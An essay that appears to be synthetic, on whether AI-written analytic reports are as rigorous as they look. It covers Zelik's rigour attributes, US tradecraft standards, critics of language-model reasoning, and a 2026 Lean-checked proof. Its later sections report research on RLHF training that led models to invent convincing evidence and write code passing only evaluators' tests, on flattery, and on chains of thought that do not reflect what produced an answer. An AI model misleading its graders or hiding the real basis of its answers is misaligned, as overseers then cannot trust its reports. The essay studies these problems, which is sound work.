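# Is AI-generated analysis as rigorous as it looks? Language models compared with experienced human analysts

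## What makes an analysis rigorous, and how much of that can a reader see?

Analysis means drawing a judgement from incomplete evidence for someone who must make a decision, as intelligence officers do for ministers and credit analysts do for banks. The analyst can rarely run an experiment to settle the matter, and the reader rarely has time to redo the work. AI systems now write analytic reports too, often in minutes, with headings, references and stated probabilities. Critics say that many of these reports have the form of expert work without the checking that should lie behind it. The dispute is about evidential rigour, meaning how thoroughly an analyst sought evidence, checked it, weighed it against alternatives and tied it to each claim.

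In an invented example, a manufacturer buys all its pump housings from one foundry. The purchasing director must decide by Friday whether to pay for a second supplier, and asks two analysts whether the foundry will fail within a year. Each analyst writes two pages. Both put the chance of failure at about 70%, list their evidence, mention a rival explanation and end with a note on confidence.

One analyst read three years of the foundry's accounts, saw that it was paying its own suppliers later and later, found a bank loan that is due in eight months, and phoned two other customers to ask about deliveries. The other analyst read two news articles about layoffs and filled in the rest of the template. This section calls the first analyst's work the checked report and the second's the quick report. The two reports have the same layout, length and conclusion, and if the foundry fails, both analysts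 will have been right.

### Eight attributes of a rigorous process

In *When Is Analysis Sufficient?*, Zelik, Patterson and Woods (2007), three researchers at Ohio State University, tried to identify what separates rigorous analysis from analysis that only looks rigorous. They started with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Investigators found that NASA managers had unknowingly relied on analyses that looked thorough but were very thin. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights that landed safely, and engineers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance matter without the engineering analysis to support that view.

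Zelik and colleagues define rigour as sufficiency, meaning whether the process went deep enough for the decision that depends on it. They reject the more obvious definition, strict adherence to a standard procedure, because good analysts work in many different ways and under very different deadlines. On this view, two news articles might be enough if a second supplier cost almost nothing and the director could cancel the contract next month, but not if the choice could stop the production line. They break rigour into eight attributes, each of which can run from low to high.

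Information search is how widely and deeply an analyst looks for information. A low-rigour search stops at whatever is easy to find, as the quick report's did with its two articles. Information validation means checking sources against one another and getting close to the origin of a claim. The analyst behind the checked report compared the accounts with what customers said about deliveries. The quick report's two articles agree, but its author never found out that both reporters had worked from the same press release. Stance analysis means working out where a source stands and how that affects the information it provides. The press release came from a trade union in the middle of pay talks, which is a reason to look further, though not to ignore it.

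Hypothesis exploration is the extent to which the analyst went beyond the first framing and considered several explanations of the data. A foundry that pays late may be running out of cash, or it may have a new owner whose policy is to delay payments. If the new owner's policy is the reason, the cash balance should rise, but the checked report's author looked and found that it had fallen. The quick report also mentions the new owner, but its author made up that explanation at the desk and dismissed it in the next line. Sensitivity analysis is an assessment of how well the conclusion would hold if a supporting source proved wrong. If the customers' accounts of late deliveries were wrong, the checked report would still have the falling cash and the loan as evidence, whereas the quick report has no evidence besides the press release. Information synthesis is how far the analyst went beyond listing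 facts, for instance by comparing how fast cash is falling with the date the loan is due.

The last two attributes involve other people. Specialist collaboration means consulting experts in the subject. An insolvency accountant told the first analyst that banks often extend such loans, and the analyst lowered the estimate from 85% to 70%. Explanation critique means having colleagues go through the chain of reasoning and point out its weak links. Neither analyst had time for that before Friday, so both reports rate low on it. This is probably normal, since Zelik and colleagues suspect that a moderate level is fairly easy to reach but that a high level on more than a couple of the attributes is hard.

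### What experienced readers could tell from the page

The eight attributes came from a small experiment in which nine professional intelligence analysts, with a median of 20 years' experience, acted as supervisors deciding whether a junior's report could go to a policy-maker. Each read two two-page briefings on the obstacles to importing liquefied natural gas into the United States. The researchers had based one on 26 documents, five hypotheses and six consultations, and the other on seven documents, three hypotheses and one consultation. The participants first judged the rigour behind each briefing from the text alone. Then they saw records of the work: search queries, documents read, hypotheses considered and notes.

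From the text alone, six of the nine participants picked the 26-document process as the more rigorous. After seeing the records, seven did, but five had switched sides, three towards the 26-document process and two away from it. Half of those who said the records had only confirmed their opinion had in fact changed it. Before seeing the records, three participants thought one of the briefings was ready to send. Afterwards only one did, and that participant chose the seven-document briefing while acknowledging that the other was based on better work.

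This is weak evidence that readers judge rigour badly. The sample was tiny, and the two briefings reached different conclusions, so participants' views on the subject could have influenced their verdicts. The supposedly rigorous process was also less rigorous than its designers had intended. They scored it on their own eight attributes and rated it moderate on six, high on information search and low on hypothesis exploration. The experiment does show that seeing the process changes the minds of experienced readers. They ranked the key documents and the list of hypotheses as the most useful records, and the folder structure as the least useful. They agreed much less on what a given record meant. Some took consultation with colleagues as a sign of thoroughness, and others as a sign that the analyst did not know the subject.

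### Written standards, and what they let a reader check

Intelligence services also judge analysis by written rules, known as tradecraft standards. The American ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The standards followed a 2004 reform law, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons. *IC Analytic Standards*, the agencies' public page on them, dates the first version to 2007 and the latest approval to June 2023.

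The directive sets five broad standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards. ODNI words all nine as things that "analytic products should" do, so a reviewer can apply them to the finished document alone, but a reader cannot check all of them equally well. The table below sorts them by what a reader needs to check them. The document is mostly enough for the first four, the next four require some knowledge of the process, and the last can be checked only once later events are known.

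| Tradecraft standard | What the page shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the customer | Whether the report answers the question and draws out the implications | Little, if readers know their own decision |
| Clear and logical argument | Whether the main message comes first and the parts agree | Whether the analyst left out contrary evidence |
| Explained change from earlier judgements | Whether the new judgement differs and why, with the earlier report to hand | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
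| Effective visual information | Whether a chart is clear and to the point | Whether the data behind it are right |
| Quality and credibility of sources | Whether the report describes its sources | Whether the description is true, and what the analyst actually read |
| Expression of uncertainty | Whether the report gives a likelihood and reasons for it | Whether the number came from weighing evidence |
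| Separation of information, assumptions and judgements | Whether the labels are there | Whether the analyst found the assumptions that matter |
| Analysis of alternatives | Whether rival explanations appear | Whether anyone tested them |
| Accurate judgements | Whether the judgement is clear enough to test | Whether it is correct |

The quick report could do well on everything in the middle column. For example, ODNI ties the word "likely" to a probability of 55–80% and forbids analysts to put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Both rules prevent real confusion, but an analyst can follow them without having read anything.

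Official reviewers rate reports against the standards on a scale with four levels, from poor to excellent, for every standard except accuracy. Van Gelder (2019), who worked with a research group that tested the scale, gives the most useful public account of it in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*. Raters in one of the group's studies complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. For example, to judge whether a report properly separates facts from assumptions, a rater has to work out what the assumptions are, which is hard, and a tired rater may just look for signs of some separation. Van Gelder also points out that there is no independent measure of quality to validate the scale against, although in another study its scores broadly agreed with the group's own expert assessments. Even so, the National Intelligence University (2024) reports that supporters and many critics agree that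 the standards improve on what came before, and that meeting them is necessary but not sufficient for good analysis.

### When the analyst is a language model

A language model is an AI system that developers train first to predict text and then to answer and act on requests. On its own, it writes from what it learned in training and what the user supplies. An agent is a language model that works in many steps with tools such as search and code. The research tools that AI companies now sell are agents. Given the question about the foundry, such a tool would typically plan some searches, open promising pages, search again based on what it found, perhaps run a calculation on the accounts, and write up the result with references. The user gets a tidy report whether the tool opened forty pages or two, and whether it read the filed accounts or found them behind a paywall and used news coverage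 instead.

Hallucination, grounding and provenance describe how the claims in such a report relate to the evidence. A hallucination is a statement or reference that a model produces without any basis in its sources, such as a court filing against the foundry that does not exist. A claim is grounded if the source or data cited for it supports it. If the filing is real but concerns a different company with the same name, the reference will pass a quick check but the claim is still ungrounded. Provenance is the record of who issued a piece of information, when and on what authority. A claim about layoffs can be grounded in a news article based only on a union's press release, and a reader who sees only the article's name will overrate the claim.

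Tradecraft standards assume an analyst who can answer for the work, an assumption that is awkward to apply to language models. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a short, undated research question from a US Air Force intelligence unit, describes models that summarise retrieved documents as too useful to ignore. It also notes that the same input can lead to different outputs and that a model may fabricate sources, and it asks how anyone could verify that such a system meets Directive 203.

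Better records may help readers see how an analysis was done. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) proposed using provenance to let people validate and explore what automated software agents produce. An agent can log every query it ran and every page it opened, which is more than most human analysts record, so its process could be easier to inspect than a person's. But a log of the pages an agent opened doesn't show whether they influenced its conclusion. Zelik and colleagues likewise distinguished access to data about a human analyst's process from insight into it. Their participants were much more interested in why an analyst had done something than in what the analyst had done.

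*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations that use public sources, distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. Intelligence is verified when a reader can trace every claim to a source, confidence levels match how often the judgements prove right, and disagreements between sources are disclosed. An analyst must also have reviewed the whole report for errors and for material planted by an adversary. Much of this isn't visible in a draft, whether a person or a model wrote it.

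### Product, process and accuracy

An analysis can be good in three separate ways. Product quality is what a reader finds on the page, namely clarity, structure and stated uncertainty. Process quality is how well the analyst did the work behind it. Accuracy is whether the conclusion is true. Hopes for Directive 203 depend on links between the three. *ODNI as an Analytic Ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) sets these out as three assumptions: that reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements.

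A good process, a good product and an accurate conclusion don't always occur together. The quick report is a good product of a poor process, and it will be accurate if the foundry fails. The checked report could easily turn out wrong, because an event with a 70% chance of happening has a 30% chance of not happening. And an analyst could do all the work in the checked report, then bury the answer in seventeen pages of notes that the director never finishes.

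Few studies have tested how strong the last link is in practice. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) studied 105 reports that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote between 2018 and 2023. They scored each report on seven of the nine American tradecraft standards, excluding whether the forecast was correct, and then checked whether the predicted event had happened. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A 70% forecast that the foundry will fail scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it fails and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it survives, so lower is better.

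More rigorous reports tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation was only weak to moderate (−0.36). The link looked stronger on a cruder test of whether forecasts came true. Among the 80 forecasts that leaned one way or the other, the successful ones had clearly higher rigour scores than the failed ones. Even so, roughly a quarter of the successful forecasts came from reports with poor rigour, and some forecasts from rigorous reports failed.

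Four of the seven standards had no significant relation to the Brier score: description of sources, separation of facts from assumptions, analysis of alternatives, and relevance. A reader cannot properly judge the first three without knowing how the analysis was done. These standards may matter little for accuracy. It is at least as plausible that the raters could score only how the reports presented sources and alternatives, and that this presentation is a poor guide to the work behind it. We cannot tell from the study which explanation is right, because Manger and van der Weide scored rigour from the written reports and had no measure of what the trainees had done.

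Comparisons between AI and human analysts are also limited, because each method measures something different. Judges who read two reports and pick the better one are assessing the finished product. Checking references against their sources tests grounding, which is one part of the process, and a forecasting tournament measures accuracy. An AI system could outperform human analysts on any one of these tests and do worse on the other two.

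## What do critics say AI analysis lacks?

Critics usually concede that AI-written analysis reads well, but they object that the process behind it lacks something. They disagree about whether that is thinking, judgement, understanding or a concern for the truth.

In the June 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, argues that earlier technology mostly changed what went into intelligence analysis. New sensors and faster computers gave analysts more data, but people still weighed it, argued about it and wrote the judgement. A language model can propose hypotheses and build a narrative, so it can shape the work while the analyst is still deciding how to frame the problem.

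Pfaff thinks this could distort what analysts believe. AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Models also produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. When analysts share these coherent, confidently worded explanations, they may spread an illusion of understanding.

Suppose the analyst in the foundry example asks a model why the foundry pays its suppliers late. Within a minute the model offers eight explanations, each in a fluent paragraph. The list looks thorough, but the analyst now has eight explanations to test by Friday instead of two, and will be tempted to keep whichever reads best.

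Pfaff also worries that junior analysts will have fewer of the discussions with mentors that teach them to think a problem through, and that models will steer everyone towards the most common interpretation. These fears are reasonable, but the essay is a short argument with no experiment behind it. Pfaff supports the claim that AI cannot think by saying that a model, if asked, will explain that it generates patterns and cannot generate new knowledge. This is poor evidence either way, because a model's answer depends on what people have written about models and how its developers trained it to reply.

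### Simulated judgement

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, has developed the critique furthest, with several groups of co-authors. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he imagines a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations would sound right, but patients would lose confidence once they learned where the knowledge came from. He argues that language models are in the same position, because they correlate where a human would judge.

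Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give the full argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, starting with how a model writes. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The foundry will probably", the word "fail" might get a probability of 0.4 and "survive" 0.3. Those numbers describe how such sentences tend to continue. The procedure doesn't check either word against the foundry's bank balance, so it produces true and false sentences in the same way. On this account, hallucination is an expected result of the design. The text is grounded only when probable wording happens to match the facts, or when something outside the model constrains it.

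The paper compares human and machine judgement at seven stages and finds a gap, or "fault line", at each. It argues that people perceive the world, take in whole situations, remember events, have goals, reason about causes, monitor their own uncertainty and have something at stake in being right, and that models do none of this. The gaps in causal reasoning and self-monitoring matter most for analysis. An analyst who understands loans can work out what would happen if the bank gave the foundry another year. On this account, a model can only reproduce how people write about such cases, and it has to produce something even where an analyst could decline to judge.

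Quattrociocchi and his co-authors call the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, and readers feel that they know something without anyone doing the work of finding out. They say this happens even when the answers are accurate. They also doubt that connecting models to search engines and documents helps much, because they think it makes a system more convincing but no more capable of knowing anything.

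### What the comparison with people found

The main experiment behind this argument comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), whose senior author was Quattrociocchi. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, to rate 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the models' answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against written criteria.

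The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, and the models wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than others. The researchers then gave the models only the web addresses, without the homepages. Gemini's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both false alarms and missed cases, fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77.

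This is the study's best evidence for the critics' view. A model that does almost as well without reading the page may be recalling the site's reputation rather than assessing the content. That would be a serious fault in an analyst, because a model that judged the foundry by its name would miss everything that had changed in the last year. But an experienced editor could also rate many news sites from their names, and reputation is some evidence.

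In the second part, 50 people with no training in judging credibility followed the same procedure as a set of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on the chosen criteria and decided whether it was reliable. The researchers could compare the two groups on 27 Italian sites. The agents identified all the unreliable sites but were far too strict, rejecting 77% of the sites that people had rated reliable. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

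The agents and the people both put factual accuracy first among the criteria. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look for. The people rarely chose that criterion and gave more weight to emotive language and the quality of the writing.

These results fit the argument badly, since the people were the ones who relied on surface features. Loru and colleagues suggest that people ranked accuracy first because they understood the content, and that the agents did so because of word associations. But both groups made the same choice, and the experiment didn't observe how either group made it. The magazine article also presents the people more favorably than the data support. It describes one experiment with 50 people and six models, in which the people drew on external facts and past events. In the published study, the six models rated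 the English sites, and a seventh model did the people's task.

The volunteers weren't analysts, 27 sites is a small sample, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The study shows that models of that period could match expert ratings partly from memory, but it doesn't show that people reason about credibility and models don't.

### Earlier versions of the critique

Two papers from 2024 made related arguments about the models of that time. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe three illusions that can affect scientists who trust AI tools as partners. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do, for example because a model predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also believe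 that a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects the views in its training data and those of its developers.

The evidence for the first illusion comes from psychology. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. Other studies found that people overestimate their own knowledge after searching the internet, as do students after answering test questions with AI help. Messeri and Crockett argue that better models and fewer hallucinations will not eliminate these illusions. Their argument is about the user, so it would hold even if the model understood the subject perfectly.

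The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who tries to make others believe what he thinks is false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, like a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading. Hicks and colleagues held that ChatGPT is at least indifferent to truth, because its designers built it to produce convincing text. They suggested more cautiously that it might also mislead people about what it is doing, which depends on whether a model can have intentions. In their view, connecting it to a database wouldn't help, because it would use the contents to make its answers more convincing. They pointed out that ChatGPT still often failed at mathematical questions with several steps when it could call on Wolfram Alpha, a powerful mathematics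 program.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that the argument has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims, and that talk of bullshit hinders sensible policy on AI in education. The argument is also hard to apply to analysis, because indifference to truth is a property of whoever wrote the report, while a purchasing director needs to know about the report itself. An indifferent analyst who follows a strict checklist may deliver better-supported work than a sincere one in a hurry.

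### Three claims that need different evidence

These critics treat three separate claims as one: that models do not reason, that their reports are worse supported than those of human analysts, and that readers cannot tell the difference. All three could be true, but none of them implies another.

A system that doesn't reason could still produce a well-supported report. A spreadsheet doesn't understand money, but its totals are more reliable than mental arithmetic. An agent could similarly pull three years of figures from the foundry's accounts and link each one to the right page. Even an analyst who reasons perfectly will write a badly supported report if they have read only two news articles.

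Poor support also doesn't mean that readers will be fooled. If the report cites a court filing that doesn't exist, a director who looks for it will find out. And if readers can't tell AI reports from human ones by quality, the two might be equally good. Readers can also struggle when no AI is involved, as intelligence analysts did in Zelik and colleagues' experiment when they compared two briefings that people had prepared.

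| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Models do not reason | Performance on problems unlike those in the training data, and studies of what happens inside the model | The steps a model writes down, which may not be what produced its answer |
| AI reports are worse supported | Checks of every claim against its source, in AI and human reports on the same question with the same access and time | A list of AI errors with no human comparison |
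| Readers cannot tell | Readers' ratings of reports whose support someone else has already measured | Readers' guesses about who wrote a report |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people about news articles, some of them written by six language models. The participants could not reliably tell the machine-written articles from the human ones. That result is about authorship, and a reader who can't tell who wrote the foundry report might still notice that its only source is a press release.

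*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well plausibility ratings separate good decisions from bad ones. The paper is about models that simulate people in social science, where a simulated person may make a senseless decision and explain it well. It uses the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen good decision gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, instead of the average rating of bad decisions, because a high average could just mean that the evaluators rate everything generously. An AUC of 1 means that the ratings separate good from bad perfectly, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that bad decisions tend to get higher ratings than good ones. The "fluency fallacy" score is 1 minus the AUC.

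Suppose a director rates four reports out of ten for how well supported they seem. The two that are well supported get 8 and 5, and the two that are poorly supported get 7 and 4. There are four ways to pair a well-supported report with a poorly supported one, and the well-supported report has the higher rating in three of them (8 against 7, 8 against 4, and 5 against 4). The AUC is 0.75 and the fluency fallacy score is 0.25, so this director can partly distinguish well-supported reports from poorly supported ones. To show that AI makes the problem worse, a study would need to find a lower AUC for AI reports than for human ones.

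*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), by researchers at the University of Aveiro in Portugal, had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds, using different assessment frameworks. The study suggests that error results from both plausible text and the shortcuts readers take. If so, "readers cannot tell" would be true only of some readers, since one who opens the references might catch a fault that another misses.

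### Does it matter whether models reason?

One reply to the critics is that we can judge a piece of work without settling how its author's mind operates. Process still matters to rigorous analysis, but we can check how an author gathered and tested evidence, such as by opening the accounts, phoning customers or testing a rival explanation, without knowing how the author thinks. A log can show whether an agent opened the accounts. Whether it understood them as a person would is a much harder question.

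People also reason badly. NASA's managers relied on thin analyses before the loss of Columbia, and the volunteers in the news experiment did no better than chance. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors accept that human judgement is slow, imperfect and biased, but say that the world, other people and institutions keep correcting it. The point about institutions is a good one, but it may not separate people from models, because colleagues and editors can correct a model's draft too.

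Some of the supposed gaps can also be tested. A model must produce an output, but that output can be a statement that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such statements as mere wording that reflects no internal signal of confidence. If that were right, a model's expressed doubts should correlate only weakly with its mistakes, and researchers can measure that correlation.

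The claim that models don't reason is hardest to defend in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found it while working with Claude, the company's language model. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant.

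In Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and what came before, so a step that only sounds right fails. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, checked the proof within a day. In an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that it is correct.

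Work done largely with a language model met this standard of rigour, which is the strictest there is. Two years earlier, language models still failed at much simpler mathematics, and Hicks and colleagues cited those failures as a sign of what kind of systems they were.

A critic could answer that Lean supplied the rigour and Claude only the text. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors acknowledge that outside mechanisms can constrain a model's output. But Lean only rejects wrong steps, and Alpöge and Claude still had to find the right ones. The claim that a language model "does not reason" is therefore not enough to make the case against AI analysis. If a system that doesn't reason can help find such a proof, we can infer very little from the phrase about the quality of its work, and certainly not that its report on the foundry will be poor. If such a system could not have done this, the claim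 is false of at least one model.

### Why most analysis has no such checker

The proof does much less to answer the other two claims. Lean could check it because people had already put the question into an exact form. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, more than a year before the proof. The director wants to know whether the foundry will fail, but "fail" could mean bankruptcy, a takeover or a month without deliveries. The analyst can choose a definition, but no program can confirm that it is the one that matters to the production line.

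A proof also starts from accepted axioms, while an analysis starts from accounts, articles and phone calls, any of which may be wrong. The steps in an analysis are also weaker than those in a valid proof, which stays valid whatever mathematicians discover next. Late payments make the foundry's failure more likely but don't imply it, and one new fact, such as a loan extension, can reverse the conclusion. Someone who checked only the written argument would not notice if the analyst had failed to ask the bank. Events will eventually show whether the foundry survived, but too late to inform the decision.

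Bad ideas also do more harm when there is no checker. A model can safely try thousands of wrong approaches to a theorem because Lean will reject them all. Pfaff's convincing but wrong hypotheses are dangerous because an analyst has to weed them out by hand.

Software can check that a quotation appears in the cited document, that a sum is right or that a statistical program runs. People still have to judge whether the analyst found the documents that mattered and gave them the right weight. Any test of the claim that AI reports are worse supported has to compare them with human reports on both points.

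Even in mathematics, a correct result can leave people without an explanation. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that explaining the argument remains a separate challenge. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem in the meantime, but a director who can't follow the reasons for a 70% estimate has no comparable guarantee that it is sound.

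Someone also has to answer for the decision. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* makes this point about doctors, whose judgements are legitimate partly because of who makes them, the standards of evidence they apply, and their commitment to accept responsibility for the outcome. General-purpose models can write text that resembles a clinical recommendation, but the resemblance doesn't show that the advice is reliable or establish who is responsible if it is wrong. Whoever signs off such advice, or the foundry report, must therefore be able to tell a well-supported judgement from one that only reads like it.

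## Why can a report look more rigorous than it is?

A poorly supported report can be hard to spot partly because of how developers build language models. Models learn to write from finished documents, which leave out much of the work behind them. Developers then train the models on people's ratings, which can reward only what the raters notice. Many models also write out their reasoning, but those steps may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Readers also tend to trust assertive, detailed text, and they rarely check more than a few claims.

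### Learning from finished reports

Most expert writing records the result of an analysis but only some of the work. A credit report on the foundry would give the conclusion and the main reasons, but probably not the searches that found nothing or the explanation the analyst dropped on the second day. A model trained on thousands of such reports can learn that analysts usually raise a rival explanation near the end and dismiss it in the next sentence, but it has much less opportunity to learn what they did before dismissing it.

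People who work with analytic reports confirm that such gaps are common. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 people from eight organisations who write, review or approve reports from security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks. The interviewees complained that many reports list facts without stating whether the alert was real, how urgent it was or why the analyst thought so. Reports also often omitted how the analyst had examined other explanations, such as a false alarm. A model trained on these reports would learn to omit the same things.

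Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a similar hypothesis about the reasoning that models write. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he suggests that a model with enough examples can imitate how the steps look on the way to a plausible result, without learning a general method of reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He says the company's model reasons as a human would, and that some well-known negative results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

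Records of agents' work are at least consistent with imitation. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined the full logs of agents doing scientific tasks. In 68% of the logs, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, an agent stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it, and in only 7%, an agent used several independent tests to check one hypothesis. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) found that agents wrote 60–150 words of reasoning per task, but only 8–65 of those words matched the facts that the task required.

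The agents carried out the steps of research without properly using the results, but the figures don't show why. An agent might ignore a result because it lost track of a long log, not because of anything it learned from expert prose. The figures also can't show that people do better without a human rate for comparison.

### Training on human approval

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers or choose the better of two. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these judgments. The developers then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

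In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three things that this procedure can confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly raises only the score. Suppose a grader has three minutes to rate a report on the foundry and can't open the accounts. A table of cash balances will impress the grader even if the figures are invented. The reward model will learn that such tables earn high ratings, and the language model will learn to produce them.

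Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. They trained the Llama model twice, each time with a different reward model, so there were three comparisons in all.

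After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that was correct barely changed. In the two versions of the reading task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 43% to 59% and from 41% to 48%. In programming, it rose from 31% to 46%. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 70% of the wrong answers after training, up from 47% before. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators thought to run.

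The study became a standard citation for the danger of approval training, but its reading experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program had cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. About 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the passage. Neither model had enough information to identify the correct answers, so the language model could mainly learn to make its answers sound convincing.

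When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. But they had also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason step by step. When they kept those changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the model still didn't gain reward at the expense of accuracy, so the missing text was not the whole explanation. They re-ran only one of the three comparisons and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

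They were also less critical of the programming result. The training program had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model was realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents.

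That reply makes the experiment relevant to analysis, because a grader who rates a research report without opening its sources is in much the same position as the reward model that wasn't given the passage. The reply still doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

Later work supports a more moderate version of the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

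*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that human raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, and that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but point out that the failures in commercial products came from optimising for users' reactions, which differ from paid annotators' ratings.

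The ratings can also be unreliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) removed inconsistent annotators from datasets in which people had judged whether text was harmful, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Those annotators were judging harm rather than rigour, but a rater who has no settled view of an answer has even more reason to judge it by how it looks.

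### Stated reasoning that did not produce the answer

Many current models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like the record of process that the intelligence analysts in Zelik and colleagues' experiment wanted to see. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that writing the steps improves accuracy, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. She also said that much of it isn't useful and can be removed.

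Several experiments support the last two points. Kambhampati's group found that replacing correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't harm a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. William Merrill and colleagues at New York University found that replacing readable steps with strings of dots gave a similar benefit. Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that 30–60% of the steps that open models wrote for mathematics questions had almost no effect on the answer.

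A chain of thought can therefore be a justification after the fact. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, where information passes from the question to the written steps and then to the answer, from unfaithful reasoning, where the question can influence the answer without going through the steps. Suppose the purchasing director mentions that the board wants to keep the foundry, and the model's estimated chance of failure drops from 70% to 40%. If the written steps discuss only the accounts, they don't explain the drop.

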